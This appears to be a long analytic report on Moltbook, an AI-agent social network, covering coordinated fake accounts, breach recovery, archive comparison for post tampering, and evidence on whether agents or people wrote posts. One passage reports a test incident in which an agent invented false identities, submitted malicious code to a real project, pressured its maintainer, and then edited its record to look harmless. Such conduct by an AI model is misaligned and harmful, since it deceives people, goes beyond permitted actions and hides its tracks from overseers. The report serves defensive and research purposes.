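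Speed alone is an unreliable sign of false accounts on a site where everyone uses software. *Autoreflection* found that 19% of the gaps between eudaemon_0's comments were shorter than a second. Two of its comments, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart. Among the 100 most active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 26% of gaps were shorter than a second. An agent that prepares several comments and submits them together will produce such gaps even if its operator has no other accounts.

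Repeated encounters between the same accounts are better evidence of coordination. If two unrelated agents each comment on 1% of posts at random, they should both comment on about one post in 10,000, or 30 in a month with 300,000 posts. If they both commented on 3,000, usually within seconds of each other, chance would not explain it. Mukherjee and colleagues use this principle to build a network that links two agents each time they take part in the same episode, which makes groups that repeatedly act together stand out.

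Real agents do not choose posts at random, so the comparison has to allow for popular threads, shared interests and heartbeats that happen to coincide. The platform can then check whether the accounts in the suspicious group share an owner, network address or registration date, information that outside researchers usually can't see.

Attackers also adapt. Li reports that the 12-second pattern disappeared after 5 February and that new commenters had different rhythms. Li recommends looking for unusual patterns in general instead of one fixed interval. An attacker can also add random delays, but long delays make the attack less effective because late votes do less to lift a post.

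A moderately suspicious pattern is enough reason to leave a group's votes out of the ranking while a person reviews the case, but not to ban the accounts automatically. Agents belonging to a group of friends, or a company's openly labelled fleet, could produce the same pattern.

### When an agent creates the accounts

All these controls rest on the assumption that a person decided to create the false accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an agent invent several false identities without instructions to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge when it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It used the identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission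 in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

The test conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Agents acted outside the test's limits in ten of 122 runs, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that the people were real.

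One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. A forum that bans an agent for running false accounts should therefore also find and close the accounts that agent created. Operators can reduce the risk by requiring their approval before an agent registers an account anywhere.

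## Recovering from a breach and deciding which records to trust

After a breach, a platform has to regain control of its data, find the false records and contact the people whose agents relied on them. Banning false accounts does not undo changes an intruder has already made.

### The recovery procedure

The order matters, because a step taken too early can destroy evidence or expose new keys.

1. Stop all writes. Staff can make the site read-only or take it offline. A read-only site still serves whatever the intruder planted, and many agents will return within half an hour, so going offline is safer until somebody has checked the pinned and top-ranked posts. If the number of posts, votes or messages changes after the stop, it has failed.

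2. Preserve the logs. Repairs overwrite evidence, and a hosting company may delete its logs within days. Staff have to decide how much to copy, since the database also holds private messages. A full encrypted copy, kept by someone outside the team that runs the site, is usually worth the privacy risk. If the logs have a gap or start after the exposure began, they can't rule out misuse in the missing hours.

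3. Close every write path. Staff can patch the known fault or rebuild the configuration from a full list of tables, stored functions, administrator accounts and scheduled jobs. Patching is quicker, but it misses anything the intruder added. The warning signs are a test write that succeeds and an administrator nobody recognises.

4. Revoke credentials. If staff did this before closing the write paths, an intruder who could still read the database would copy the new keys. Staff can cancel only the keys that someone has misused, or all of them. If the whole table was readable, they should cancel all of them, along with claim codes, staff logins and the server's own secret key. The reset has failed if an old key still works or can be exchanged for a new one.

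5. Verify owners again. The intruder may have changed the ownership records, so staff need outside evidence, such as the dated X post with which an operator claimed her agent. Staff also have to decide what to do with agents nobody had claimed. Suspending them is safer than giving them to the first person who asks. Two people claiming one agent, or one X account suddenly claiming dozens, may mean that somebody is using stolen codes.

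6. Find and repair changed records. Restoring a full backup is quick, but it erases every genuine post made since, and it helps only if the backup predates the breach. Repairing records one by one keeps the genuine posts but misses changes nobody finds. Staff should save each altered version for investigators and label the restored post. The repair is incomplete if an author disputes the restored text or a vote total doesn't match the individual votes.

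7. Warn operators whose agents read suspect content. A short general notice should go out on the first day, and the details can follow. If the server logs are complete, staff can send the details only to operators whose agents requested a false post. Otherwise they should write to everyone. Email is better than a forum post, which an agent might read without telling its operator. If an agent repeats the false claim in a new session, the warning has not worked.

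8. Publish the exposure window. Staff can give the period in which they found misuse, or the longer period in which misuse was possible. The longer one is the right choice, because a lack of evidence may only reflect missing logs. Each kind of data needs its own start and end. An unexplained change outside the published window means that the investigation has to reopen.

### What key resets and restored posts leave behind

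A key reset stops further impersonation because the platform checks the key each time a request arrives, but it does not affect posts already in the database. Suppose a thief used patchwatch's key on 31 January to recommend a package version with a known security hole. After the reset, the recommendation would stay up under patchwatch's name. Staff couldn't find it by searching for invalid keys, because the key was valid when the thief used it. They would need a request log showing an unfamiliar network address, or patchwatch's operator would have to disown the post.

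Restoring or removing the post has a similar limit. An agent that read the false recommendation may have saved it to its memory files, where it can mislead the agent in later sessions, as in the heartbeat experiments. The platform can't edit those files, and the agent may never see the correction.

The saved note may not mention Moltbook, so an operator who searches for that name could miss it. She should search for details of the claim, such as the package name, version number or wallet address in the platform's warning. She should also check which personality files, task lists and skills have changed since the exposure began. Restoring the agent's files from an earlier copy is more thorough, but it erases anything useful the agent has learned since that copy was made.

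The platform should not post a message that tells agents to delete the memory themselves. Such a message would look just like a prompt injection, and an agent that obeyed it might also obey a forged one.

### Moltbook's response

The public record covers the first half of the procedure much better than the second.

| Step | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| Stop writes | Moltbook repaired the database while the site was live, then went offline, most likely the next day |
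| Preserve logs | Nothing |
| Close write paths | Direct database writes blocked within three hours of Wiz's first message; nothing on staff accounts or instruction files |
| Revoke credentials | Reports that Moltbook reset all agent keys; nothing on claim codes |
| Verify owners again | Li's account that operators had to log in again; nothing on whether staff checked ownership |
| Find and repair records | Moltbook deleted Wiz's test post; nothing on any other record |
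| Warn operators | No known warning about suspect posts |
| Publish the window | Wiz published closing times; nobody has published an opening time |

Moltbook may have done more in private. But without a public report, an operator can't tell whether anyone looked for false posts or whether her agent read one.

Further evidence suggests that the shutdown was only partial. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, examined an outside archive of Moltbook and found 39 hourly snapshots of site statistics between 10:38 UTC on 31 January and 04:21 on 2 February. If the API had stopped responding at 17:35 on 1 February, the more likely of Li's two start times, there should have been about 31. Moltbook may have blocked new posts while still letting agents read old ones, or the archive's software may have kept recording snapshots without fresh data.

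Deleting the test post was reasonable, but deletion would be a poor way to handle a real attack. The original text belonged to somebody, and Wiz says it has deleted all the data it accessed. Unless Moltbook has a backup, the original may now exist only in an outsider's crawl or on the author's computer.

Moltbook's posts were vulnerable during at least two periods. Anyone with the public database key could edit existing posts until 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Someone with a copied agent key could publish new posts as that agent until the site stopped accepting posts or the keys were reset, whichever came first. A post from the afternoon of 1 February may therefore be unaltered but still written by an impersonator.

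### Comparing copies of old posts

Without a transparency log, an auditor can look for edits by comparing the site with earlier copies. These may be Moltbook's own backups or crawls by outside programs. A crawl downloads the site's posts as they appear at that time. Suppose patchwatch recommended version 2.4 on 30 January, a crawler saved the post two minutes later, and an intruder changed "2.4" to "2.1" the next day. A second crawl on 5 February would contain "2.1", and comparing it with the first would reveal the edit.

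If both crawls had taken place after the edit, both would contain "2.1". Ten more crawls in February would also contain it, but would add no evidence about the original. An auditor therefore needs to know when a crawler downloaded each post, which can be much later than the date on the post.

Backups can also cover votes and private messages, but they have the same limit. Daily backups could narrow the time of an edit to a single day, though they would miss a change that an intruder made and reversed between two backups.

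Several groups have published Moltbook data. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MolbookTraces, and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) describes a second crawl of the same period. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) documents the archive that Eziz used. *MoltNet* combines ten public sources, including TrustAIRLab and joinmassive.

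| Data set | Posts | Dates of posts | Main limit for finding edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAIRLab | 44,000 | 27–31 January | Download times need checking |
| joinmassive | 111,000 | 27 January–2 February | Download times need checking |
| MolbookTraces | 370,737 | 28 January–8 February | Covers only 51.7% of posts |
| Moltbook Files | 232,000 | 27 January–7 February | Lacks deleted posts and masks some text |
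| *MoltNet* | 1.04 million | 27 January–28 February | Merges several copies of a post into one |
| Observatory Archive | 2.6 million | 27 January–14 April | Keeps only the latest version of each post |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 4.19 million | 27 January–6 October | Nearly complete for the launch weeks, but describes no version history |

The best candidates for early copies are the five sources in *MoltNet* whose posts end on 30 or 31 January, because their crawlers may have finished before Moltbook fixed the database. The auditor should use the original files rather than the merged data. *MoltNet* keeps a history of votes, but for fields that shouldn't change, it uses the more complete value. If this rule covers the text of posts, an intruder's longer version would replace the original, and the merged data would not show the change.

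The Observatory's software requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and records when it downloaded each one, so it could have saved many posts before anyone had time to change them. But its published files keep only the most recent version and do not record what changed. An older export would be more useful, if somebody kept one. *moltbook data repository*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced a full download of the site and plans for new copies as often as every five minutes. If a series of these copies from January survives, it could date an edit to within minutes.

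Comments from the exposure window are harder to check. Eziz found no archived comments for the 41.7 hours from 10:38 on 31 January, although the Observatory recorded 38,166 posts in that period. The gap covers the last 14 hours in which posts were editable. Gautam and colleagues say regular comment collection began only on 2 February. By then, any edit made through the open database would already have been in place.

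#### Missing posts and false differences

A post may be missing from a crawl because the crawler never captured it. Moltbook had about 717,541 posts when the MolbookTraces team collected its data, and the data set lacks nearly 347,000 of them. The Observatory could capture at most 36,000 new posts a day as they appeared, fewer than Moltbook received on 31 January. During that day's largest flood, it would have captured 50 posts out of thousands. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers 92.8% of posts up to 29 March, which still leaves out about 170,000.

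A missing post is more likely to have been deleted if an early crawl contains it and several nearly complete later crawls do not. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi et al.) also records whether Moltbook had marked a post as deleted, which can help identify ordinary removals. An intruder who erased the row from the database would leave no such mark.

Some differences between copies come from how researchers processed the data. Brach and colleagues collapsed repeated spaces, replaced spam with a marker and masked personal information, so a hash of their text can differ from a hash of the original even when nobody has tampered with the post. The MolbookTraces team removed duplicates with SimHash, a fingerprint that stays similar when a text changes slightly. If the crawler had saved a post both before and after an intruder changed one digit, this step might have discarded one version. It is unclear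 how the team applied SimHash, because 32.9% of the remaining posts still have an identical title and body.

An auditor should match posts by ID, check the download times and undo differences in formatting before comparing the text. Any remaining difference is a reason to ask the author, who may have made the change.

Wiz's test edit is a good way to check whether comparing archives can reveal tampering. The company published the post's ID and the replacement text. A crawl from before the test should contain the original text, one from the next few hours should contain the replacement, and a later one should not contain the post at all. If the comparison doesn't reveal this edit, it probably won't reveal others like it. No published study is known to have tried this.

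Vote totals are worth comparing in the same way. *Agents in the Wild* found three posts with scores above 700,000 by early February, while the highest score in the Observatory is 8,014. Moltbook may have removed false votes, or the Observatory may have missed these posts or saved them before the votes arrived. The post IDs and download times could help show which explanation is right.

### How many posts to check

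Software can compare every post for which two copies exist. Sampling is more useful for checks that take human work, such as asking operators whether their agents wrote a post. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 posts at random from the roughly 700,000 published in the first 12 days and finds that none has changed. If a share *p* of all posts had changed, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

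(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the 700,000 posts had changed, though that could still be about 700 posts.

Now suppose an intruder altered only ten posts. The sample contains 0.43% of all posts, so each altered post has a 99.57% chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is 0.9957¹⁰, or about 96%, which gives the auditor about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 181,000 posts.

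A sample is much more likely to include an altered post if it leaves out posts that appeared after the database was fixed. The joinmassive data set has 111,000 posts up to 2 February, so perhaps 100,000 existed when the fix made direct editing impossible. If the ten altered posts are among those, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one.

The 0.1% bound also assumes the auditor can recognise a change in every sampled post. If she draws 3,000 posts from the whole site but can compare them only with MolbookTraces, she will find copies of about 1,550. Even if every copy predates any edit, the bound rises to about 0.19%, and it is weak evidence about the posts without copies if they differ from the rest.

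Random checks are enough for broad statistics. If tampering changed at most 0.1% of posts, it can shift the share of posts about cryptocurrency, for example, by at most 0.1 percentage points. But random checks are a poor way to find a targeted attack, because an intruder would choose posts that many agents read or act on.

The auditor should therefore individually check every pinned or top-ranked post, and every post that contains a wallet address, an installation command or advice about software versions. Gautam and colleagues count 1,174 posts with a score above 100 in 78 days, and a team could check several times that many.

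The best evidence for an individual post may be the agent's session log on the author's computer, if it still contains the text the agent sent. Replies that quote the post can also help. Screenshots are weaker evidence. Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which found that some viral screenshots showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. But because the database was open in January, a missing post could also have been real and later deleted.

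### How studies treat data from the exposure window

Studies of Moltbook generally treat the recorded text and author of a post as correct. No known published study has checked its data for edits or repeated its analysis specifically to exclude the exposure window. How much this matters depends on how much of a study's data comes from those days and what the study concludes from it.

All 44,000 posts in the TrustAIRLab data set date from before Moltbook blocked direct editing, so a study that uses only this data set can't compare its results with later posts. In De Marzo and colleagues' crawl, 100,000 posts from that period would make up only 2.4% of the total. Posts in the crawl also lose attention at a similar rate in seven monthly groups from February to August, all after the breach. Their early finding about how comments are distributed across posts changed when they added later data.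 They attribute the early result to the launch period, which is plausible, but the early data also come from the days when the platform was least secure.

Eziz's results on reply speed hold up well. Because of the gap in the archive, he repeated his analysis using only comments posted after it, which make up almost 99% of his sample. In that subset, 9.71% of comments received a reply, compared with 9.60% in the full data, and the median reply time was 4.55 seconds in both. The subset also excludes the period when the database was open to direct edits, although he was not testing for tampering.

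A breach can distort findings about particular agents more easily than overall rates. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) found political propaganda in 7,012 of 673,127 posts, or about 1%, and ten agents had written 24% of those 7,012 posts. They acknowledge that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents, but they do not separately analyze posts made on the days when agents' keys were exposed. A few stolen keys could change which agents are in the top ten without much affecting the overall rate.

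*Behind the Prompt* describes agents' identities as verified through their owners' X accounts, but in January anyone with a copied key could post from a claimed account. Li's study uses the shutdown as a natural experiment, so it needs reliable records of who posted before the shutdown and when.

The usual data checks do not test for tampering. Gautam and colleagues checked whether each comment belonged to a post in the archive, and all but 33 of 1,213,007 did. An edited post would pass this check because it keeps its ID. The 33 exceptions could be replies to deleted posts or to posts the crawler missed, so a search for deletions could sensibly start with them.

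Researchers can deal with much of the problem by repeating their analysis without posts created before 00:44 UTC on 1 February. For conclusions about who wrote what, they should leave out everything before the restart on 3 February. If the results barely change, tampering in the excluded period probably had little effect on them. A study that quotes one January post as evidence of an agent's behaviour needs a copy saved before any likely edit, and the operator's confirmation that her agent wrote it.

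## Judging whether posts came from agents or people

A researcher can confirm that nobody altered a post and still be wrong about who wrote it. An operator normally has access to her agent's API key, so she can post under its name. Suppose an agent's account posts a plan for a private language that people can't read. A language model may have come up with the idea during a heartbeat, the operator may have asked for it, or she may have typed it herself as a joke. The text could be identical in all three cases, but only the first would show how agents behave when nobody is directing them.

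Readers who act on posts also need to know whether agents or people were behind them. When twenty agents recommend the same version of a software package, their agreement means little if one person dictated all the posts. After a harmful post, the platform's staff need to know whether to look for a person with bad intentions or an agent that misread its instructions.

No agent on Moltbook is free of human influence. According to *When Agents Talk*, operators' configuration files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. A post can therefore be treated as autonomous if software wrote it without anyone asking for that particular post.

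### Viral posts traced to people

In Moltbook's first days, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post that called for private spaces where people could not watch agents talk. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026).

Harlan Stewart's check of viral screenshots included three about agents communicating in private. Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Daily Dot described a user who published screenshots of how they had told their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". A Wired reporter found it fairly easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*

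These cases show that posts were easy to fake and that some of the most widely shared ones were fake. They can't be used to estimate how common fakes were, because people mostly checked posts that had already gone viral, and hoaxers have good reason to write the kind of dramatic post that spreads.

A commercial motive also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because an agent can promote its operator's product in posts the operator doesn't write. The agent eudaemon_0 posted mostly about trust between agents, which matched its work on a security tool for its operator. But in *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis concludes from the timing of its posts that software was posting.

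Setting up an agent generally takes explicit human direction, but a scheduled agent can then post for days without a new instruction. Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai therefore went further than the evidence allows when he said, "Nothing happens without explicit human direction", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026).

### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by their timing. A scheduled agent should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever she feels like it. For each account with at least five posts, Li took the gaps between consecutive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

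coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. An account that posted at purely random times would score about 1. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent may reply at once when another agent mentions it.

The table works through three invented accounts, using population standard deviations.

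| Account | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled agent | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| Agent prompted in a burst, then left alone | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 15.2 | 4.0 | 6.47 | 1.62 | Human-influenced |
| Scheduled agent, offline for a day | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 28 | 8.0 | 8.94 | 1.12 | Human-influenced |

The method gets the last account wrong. Nobody prompted this agent, and its one long gap appeared only because its operator closed her laptop for a day. The five regular gaps are each 4 hours below the mean of 8 hours, and the long one is 20 hours above it. The squared differences add up to 480. Dividing by six gives 80, whose square root is 8.94, and dividing that by the mean gives 1.12.

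Li could classify 9,838 of 55,932 accounts and found that 15.3% of those were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous. The other 46,094 had posted fewer than five times. As a share of all the accounts, the autonomous group was 2.7% and the human-influenced group 9.6%. These figures don't show whether people were behind most accounts on Moltbook.

### Why irregular timing is weak evidence

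Lewis accepts that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, but calls irregularity "only evidential". An agent may post off schedule because another program triggered it, because the platform made it wait and retry, or because its operator ran out of credit for the language model. It may also wake on time and decide not to post.

Skipping posts can be enough to make an agent on a perfectly regular schedule look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts at random half the time. Its long-run coefficient is the square root of 1 − 0.5, or 0.71, which puts it in Li's ambiguous group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakes. Some agents are much more selective. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) put standard questions to agents about their Moltbook posts, and one answered, "Most of what I draft never posts."

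High scores can also come from scripts. Li found a cluster of 118 identical "Karma for Karma" posts from accounts that all had very irregular timing. The same text was part of the flood of 31 January. A person presumably started a script, but nobody typed or requested those posts one at a time. Li's human-influenced class therefore mixes people writing as agents, operators prompting agents, and bulk posting by software.

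A low score is better evidence, but it suggests only that the account posts on a schedule. An operator could write twenty posts herself and have a program publish one every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat this way.

### Where six viral themes began

Li also searched for the earliest item that matched keywords for each of six themes, then checked the timing of the account that posted it. The last column shows how much more common the theme was before the shutdown than after it.

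| Theme | First match (UTC) | First author's timing | Before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 2.53 |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.48 |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 2.88 |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.22 |
| "My human" | Not given | Could not be classified | 3.93 |
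| Secret languages | Not given | Could not be classified | 1.55 |

None of the six began with an account that Li classed as autonomous. This isn't decisive, because only four of the first authors had a timing class and only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were classed as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random from the classifiable ones would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous account.

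The first post to match a theme's keywords may also have little to do with what made the theme popular. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and more consistent with careful human writing. Current language models write such posts easily, so the style is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

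Li doesn't name the author, but the description closely fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus that *Autoreflection* cites. On the night of 28 January, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. If Li's first match is the same post, these comments came from an account that Li counted as irregular. A person could still have written the post and left the comments to the agent.

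The themes' declines in popularity are no better as evidence. Li takes them as a sign that the themes depended on people who had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown. But all six themes declined, including "my human", a theme Li attributes to the skill file, and internet fads often fade within days.

### Testing the shutdown evidence

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-controlled, so the method had to be checked in other ways. Two possible checks, promotional language in an account's posts and the profile of its owner's X account, had no significant association with the account's timing class. Li interprets this as a sign that these signals measure different things. That may be right, but the shutdown remains the main support for the method.

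The shutdown was a natural experiment, an outside event that might affect human-operated and scheduled agents differently. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, because scheduled agents had to wait for their operators to notice the key reset and log in again.

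That conflicts with the paper's other statement that some agents needed no manual reconfiguration. Li uses that statement to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% on 30 January–2 February to 47.9% on 3–6 February, arguing that scheduled agents resumed before human operators returned. Both accounts could be true if irregular accounts dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days. But the two explanations make opposite assumptions about who had to reconfigure, and the test can't fail if either order of return counts as confirmation.

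The baseline is also unclear. The paper gives 36.9% as the overall share of irregular authors, but its own classification puts 54.8% of accounts above 1.0. The early share is about 51 percentage points higher than the first figure and 33 points higher than the second.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes timing irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, with one 48-hour gap in between, would score 1.27 with the minimum of five posts and 1.11 if it posted throughout Li's fourteen days. With a number of posts between those extremes, it could score as high as 1.59. Li's method would class it as human-influenced in every case.

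Authors who posted soon after the restart were probably more likely than others to have also posted before the shutdown, so more of them would have this gap in their record. That could produce much of the 87.7% without any difference in who controlled the accounts. The later rise in the autonomous share has a similar explanation, because Li calculated it from short windows after the restart, which contain no such gap. Operators may also have tested new agents by hand during the launch and then let them run on their schedules.

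A fairer test would score each account using only its posts from before the shutdown, then record when the account returned. Researchers would first need to find out whether old keys still worked, then fix their prediction before running the test.

### Competing estimates of human control

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X. To check that people posing as agents had not produced their results, they flagged suspicious accounts in two ways. One applied Li's threshold of 1.0. The other flagged an account that met at least three of four conditions:

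- Less than 10% of its posts appeared between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time.
- It was inactive for more than 12 hours in a row.
- Its hourly post counts were more uneven than those of 90% of accounts.
- More than 90% of its posts appeared at the weekend.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives another low estimate, from posting patterns and what operators disclosed in profiles.

| Source | Accounts | Sign of human control | Share |
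|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 9,838 with at least five posts | Coefficient above 1.0 | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10,659 with a linked X account | Coefficient above 1.0 | 20.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | The same accounts | At least three of four conditions | 8.8% |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | 4,217 active posters, after removing spam | Posting patterns and profile disclosures | 15–20% |

Li's 54.8% and Luo and colleagues' 20.1% conflict much less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues give their shares as percentages of all 10,659 agents, but only 4,197 had the three posts needed for a timing score. The 2,142 agents above Li's threshold make up 51% of those, which is close to Li's result. By the same calculation, Luo and colleagues' 8.8% becomes 22.4%. The agreement shows that the threshold gives similar results in overlapping data, but not that half the accounts were under human control.

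The four conditions also have problems. Midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Singapore, so a person posting from Singapore could easily pass the overnight check. The data end on Monday 2 February, so an agent that joined on Saturday might have nearly all its posts at the weekend because it was new.

The researchers don't describe how they arrived at the 15–20% estimate, so nobody can check how they weighed the two kinds of evidence. Disclosures also miss operators who keep quiet, and filtering out spam removes many accounts that people ran through scripts. None of the four figures is a reliable estimate of the share of human-controlled accounts on Moltbook.

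### Why a single post can't settle the question

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that better detection would not solve the problem for individual posts. Suppose an agent writes a thoughtful post about memory at 3 p.m. It may have acted on its own initiative, or its operator may have privately told it to write on that subject, in that style and at that time. An outside observer sees the same text, time, forum, votes and replies either way, so the public record cannot prove which explanation is true.

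The argument applies to any method that uses only public data, including Li's. Such methods can't provide certainty, but they can still support reasonable judgements. For example, an operator could have dictated every routine greeting her agent posted, but few people would bother. Private records can also help. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that a platform could partly resolve the question by disclosing agents' instructions, and an operator's session log might show whether she asked for a post.

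The platform's staff can see which software connects to the site. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded how six web agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers connected to a test website and used its pages. Their classifier told them apart with 100% accuracy. On a forum that agents use through an API, staff would have the connection data but no mouse movements or clicks. Even if staff identified the software perfectly, they would not know who chose the words, because an operator can dictate a post to a genuine agent.

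### What fast reactions can show

Speed can show that software wrote a post. If a detailed response appears two seconds after an unexpected event, no person had time to write it or tell an agent what to say. But Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that a slow response could come from either a person or an agent.

A fast response is evidence that an agent wrote the text only if the text depends on an event that a person could not have prepared for. Lewis relies mainly on short gaps between an agent's own comments, such as the 34 gaps of less than a second among 522 posts and comments by an agent called Ronin. Those gaps show that software submitted the comments, but a person could have prepared the texts earlier and had a script send them together. That becomes implausible when each comment answers a different new post.

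Most reactions are too slow to show whether an agent or a person was behind them. On 4 February, an account called SHAKEAI falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had joined its project, and eudaemon_0 denied it six minutes later. That was enough time for eudaemon_0's operator to have seen the claim and asked for a denial. Even an instant reply might follow a standing order, such as "deny any false claim about us". A fast reply can therefore show that software chose the words, but not what part the operator played.

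### What group patterns can show

Groups of agents can differ measurably even when nobody can classify individual posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked agents by karma, email verification, ownership claim, followers and the ratio of comments to posts, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. One-off activity was about three times as common in the bottom group, and its members took part in fewer forums. The top group received 1.6 times as many upvotes, but this is partly circular because karma counts upvotes and makes up a fifth of the ranking.

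Such rankings can help a researcher choose better data. They don't show which group people controlled more, since a verified owner may dictate every post and an unclaimed agent may run for weeks without human intervention.

Luo and colleagues found that agents, as a group, resembled their own operators. Across topics, values, emotions and writing style, 37 of 43 features showed a significant match. On a measure of similarity in meaning, agents and their real owners scored 0.287 on average, compared with 0.205 for random pairs. People posting as their agents would produce the same pattern, but 36 of the 37 matches remained after the researchers removed accounts flagged by the four conditions, and 32 remained after they removed accounts above Li's threshold.

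The individual matches were too weak to identify who is behind a post, with no correlation above 0.18. But they suggest that an operator's habits influence her agent's writing even when she doesn't direct each post. Luo and colleagues think this happens mainly through everyday use, though they could not see the private configuration files that might also explain it.

### Effects on research

Doubts about authorship have changed what researchers claim. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* limits its findings to text that its scoring rules flag as "agent-like", because the study did not check whether the accounts were human. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) apply Li's timing idea to creators of cryptocurrency tokens, but call regular activity only "automation-consistent".

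Li's conclusion changed between versions. An earlier version, quoted by the magazine Complex, traced three of the six viral themes to accounts with irregular timing. The February version says that four showed strong signs of human origin. The added theme is hostility to humans. The account that first posted it still had ambiguous timing, but Li counted the theme because it declined so sharply after the restart, which is weaker evidence than timing.

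Other results also depend on the timing classes. Li reports that threads started by accounts classed as human-influenced drew 24.3 comments on average, compared with 14.7 for those classed as autonomous. Without better evidence of who controlled the accounts, it is safer to treat this as a difference between irregular and regular posters.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the practical harm by training a click model, which predicts what users will choose, on agents' upvotes. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen upvoted item above one without an upvote, so guessing scores 0.5. When agents from the bottom group made up half the training data, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586, which the researchers report as an 8.5% loss. The model's advantage over guessing, already modest, shrank by almost two-fifths.

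This experiment shows that poorly validated accounts can make agent data less useful. It doesn't measure the effect of human control, because the researchers could not tell which accounts people controlled.

### Effects on readers' trust

No known published survey has asked Moltbook's readers or operators how much they trust its posts, or whether the exposed fakes changed their minds. No known experiment has shown people the same post with different information about its author.

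The remaining evidence is indirect. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, Karpathy first called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and then "a dumpster fire". He was warning about the danger to people's computers and private data, so his remark is weak evidence of whether he doubted that agents wrote the posts. Li mentions a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends on its popularity, that rose 1,800% in price on the idea that machines had become sentient. Some buyers may have believed it, while others may only have expected the price to keep rising.

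Long and Huang propose telling users how activity was produced, without claiming to know whether a person or a program was responsible. A forum could show how many agents an owner runs and whether a post arrived during a burst from related accounts. It could also label posts from scheduled runs, but it would have to rely on the agent's software to report them, and operators can modify that software. A trial could measure whether such labels change what readers believe.

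Usage figures don't show whether agents or people wrote the posts. Activity has fallen sharply since the launch, but that could be because operators lost interest, worried about security or stopped paying for the models. The figures also count only agents that post and leave out human readers.
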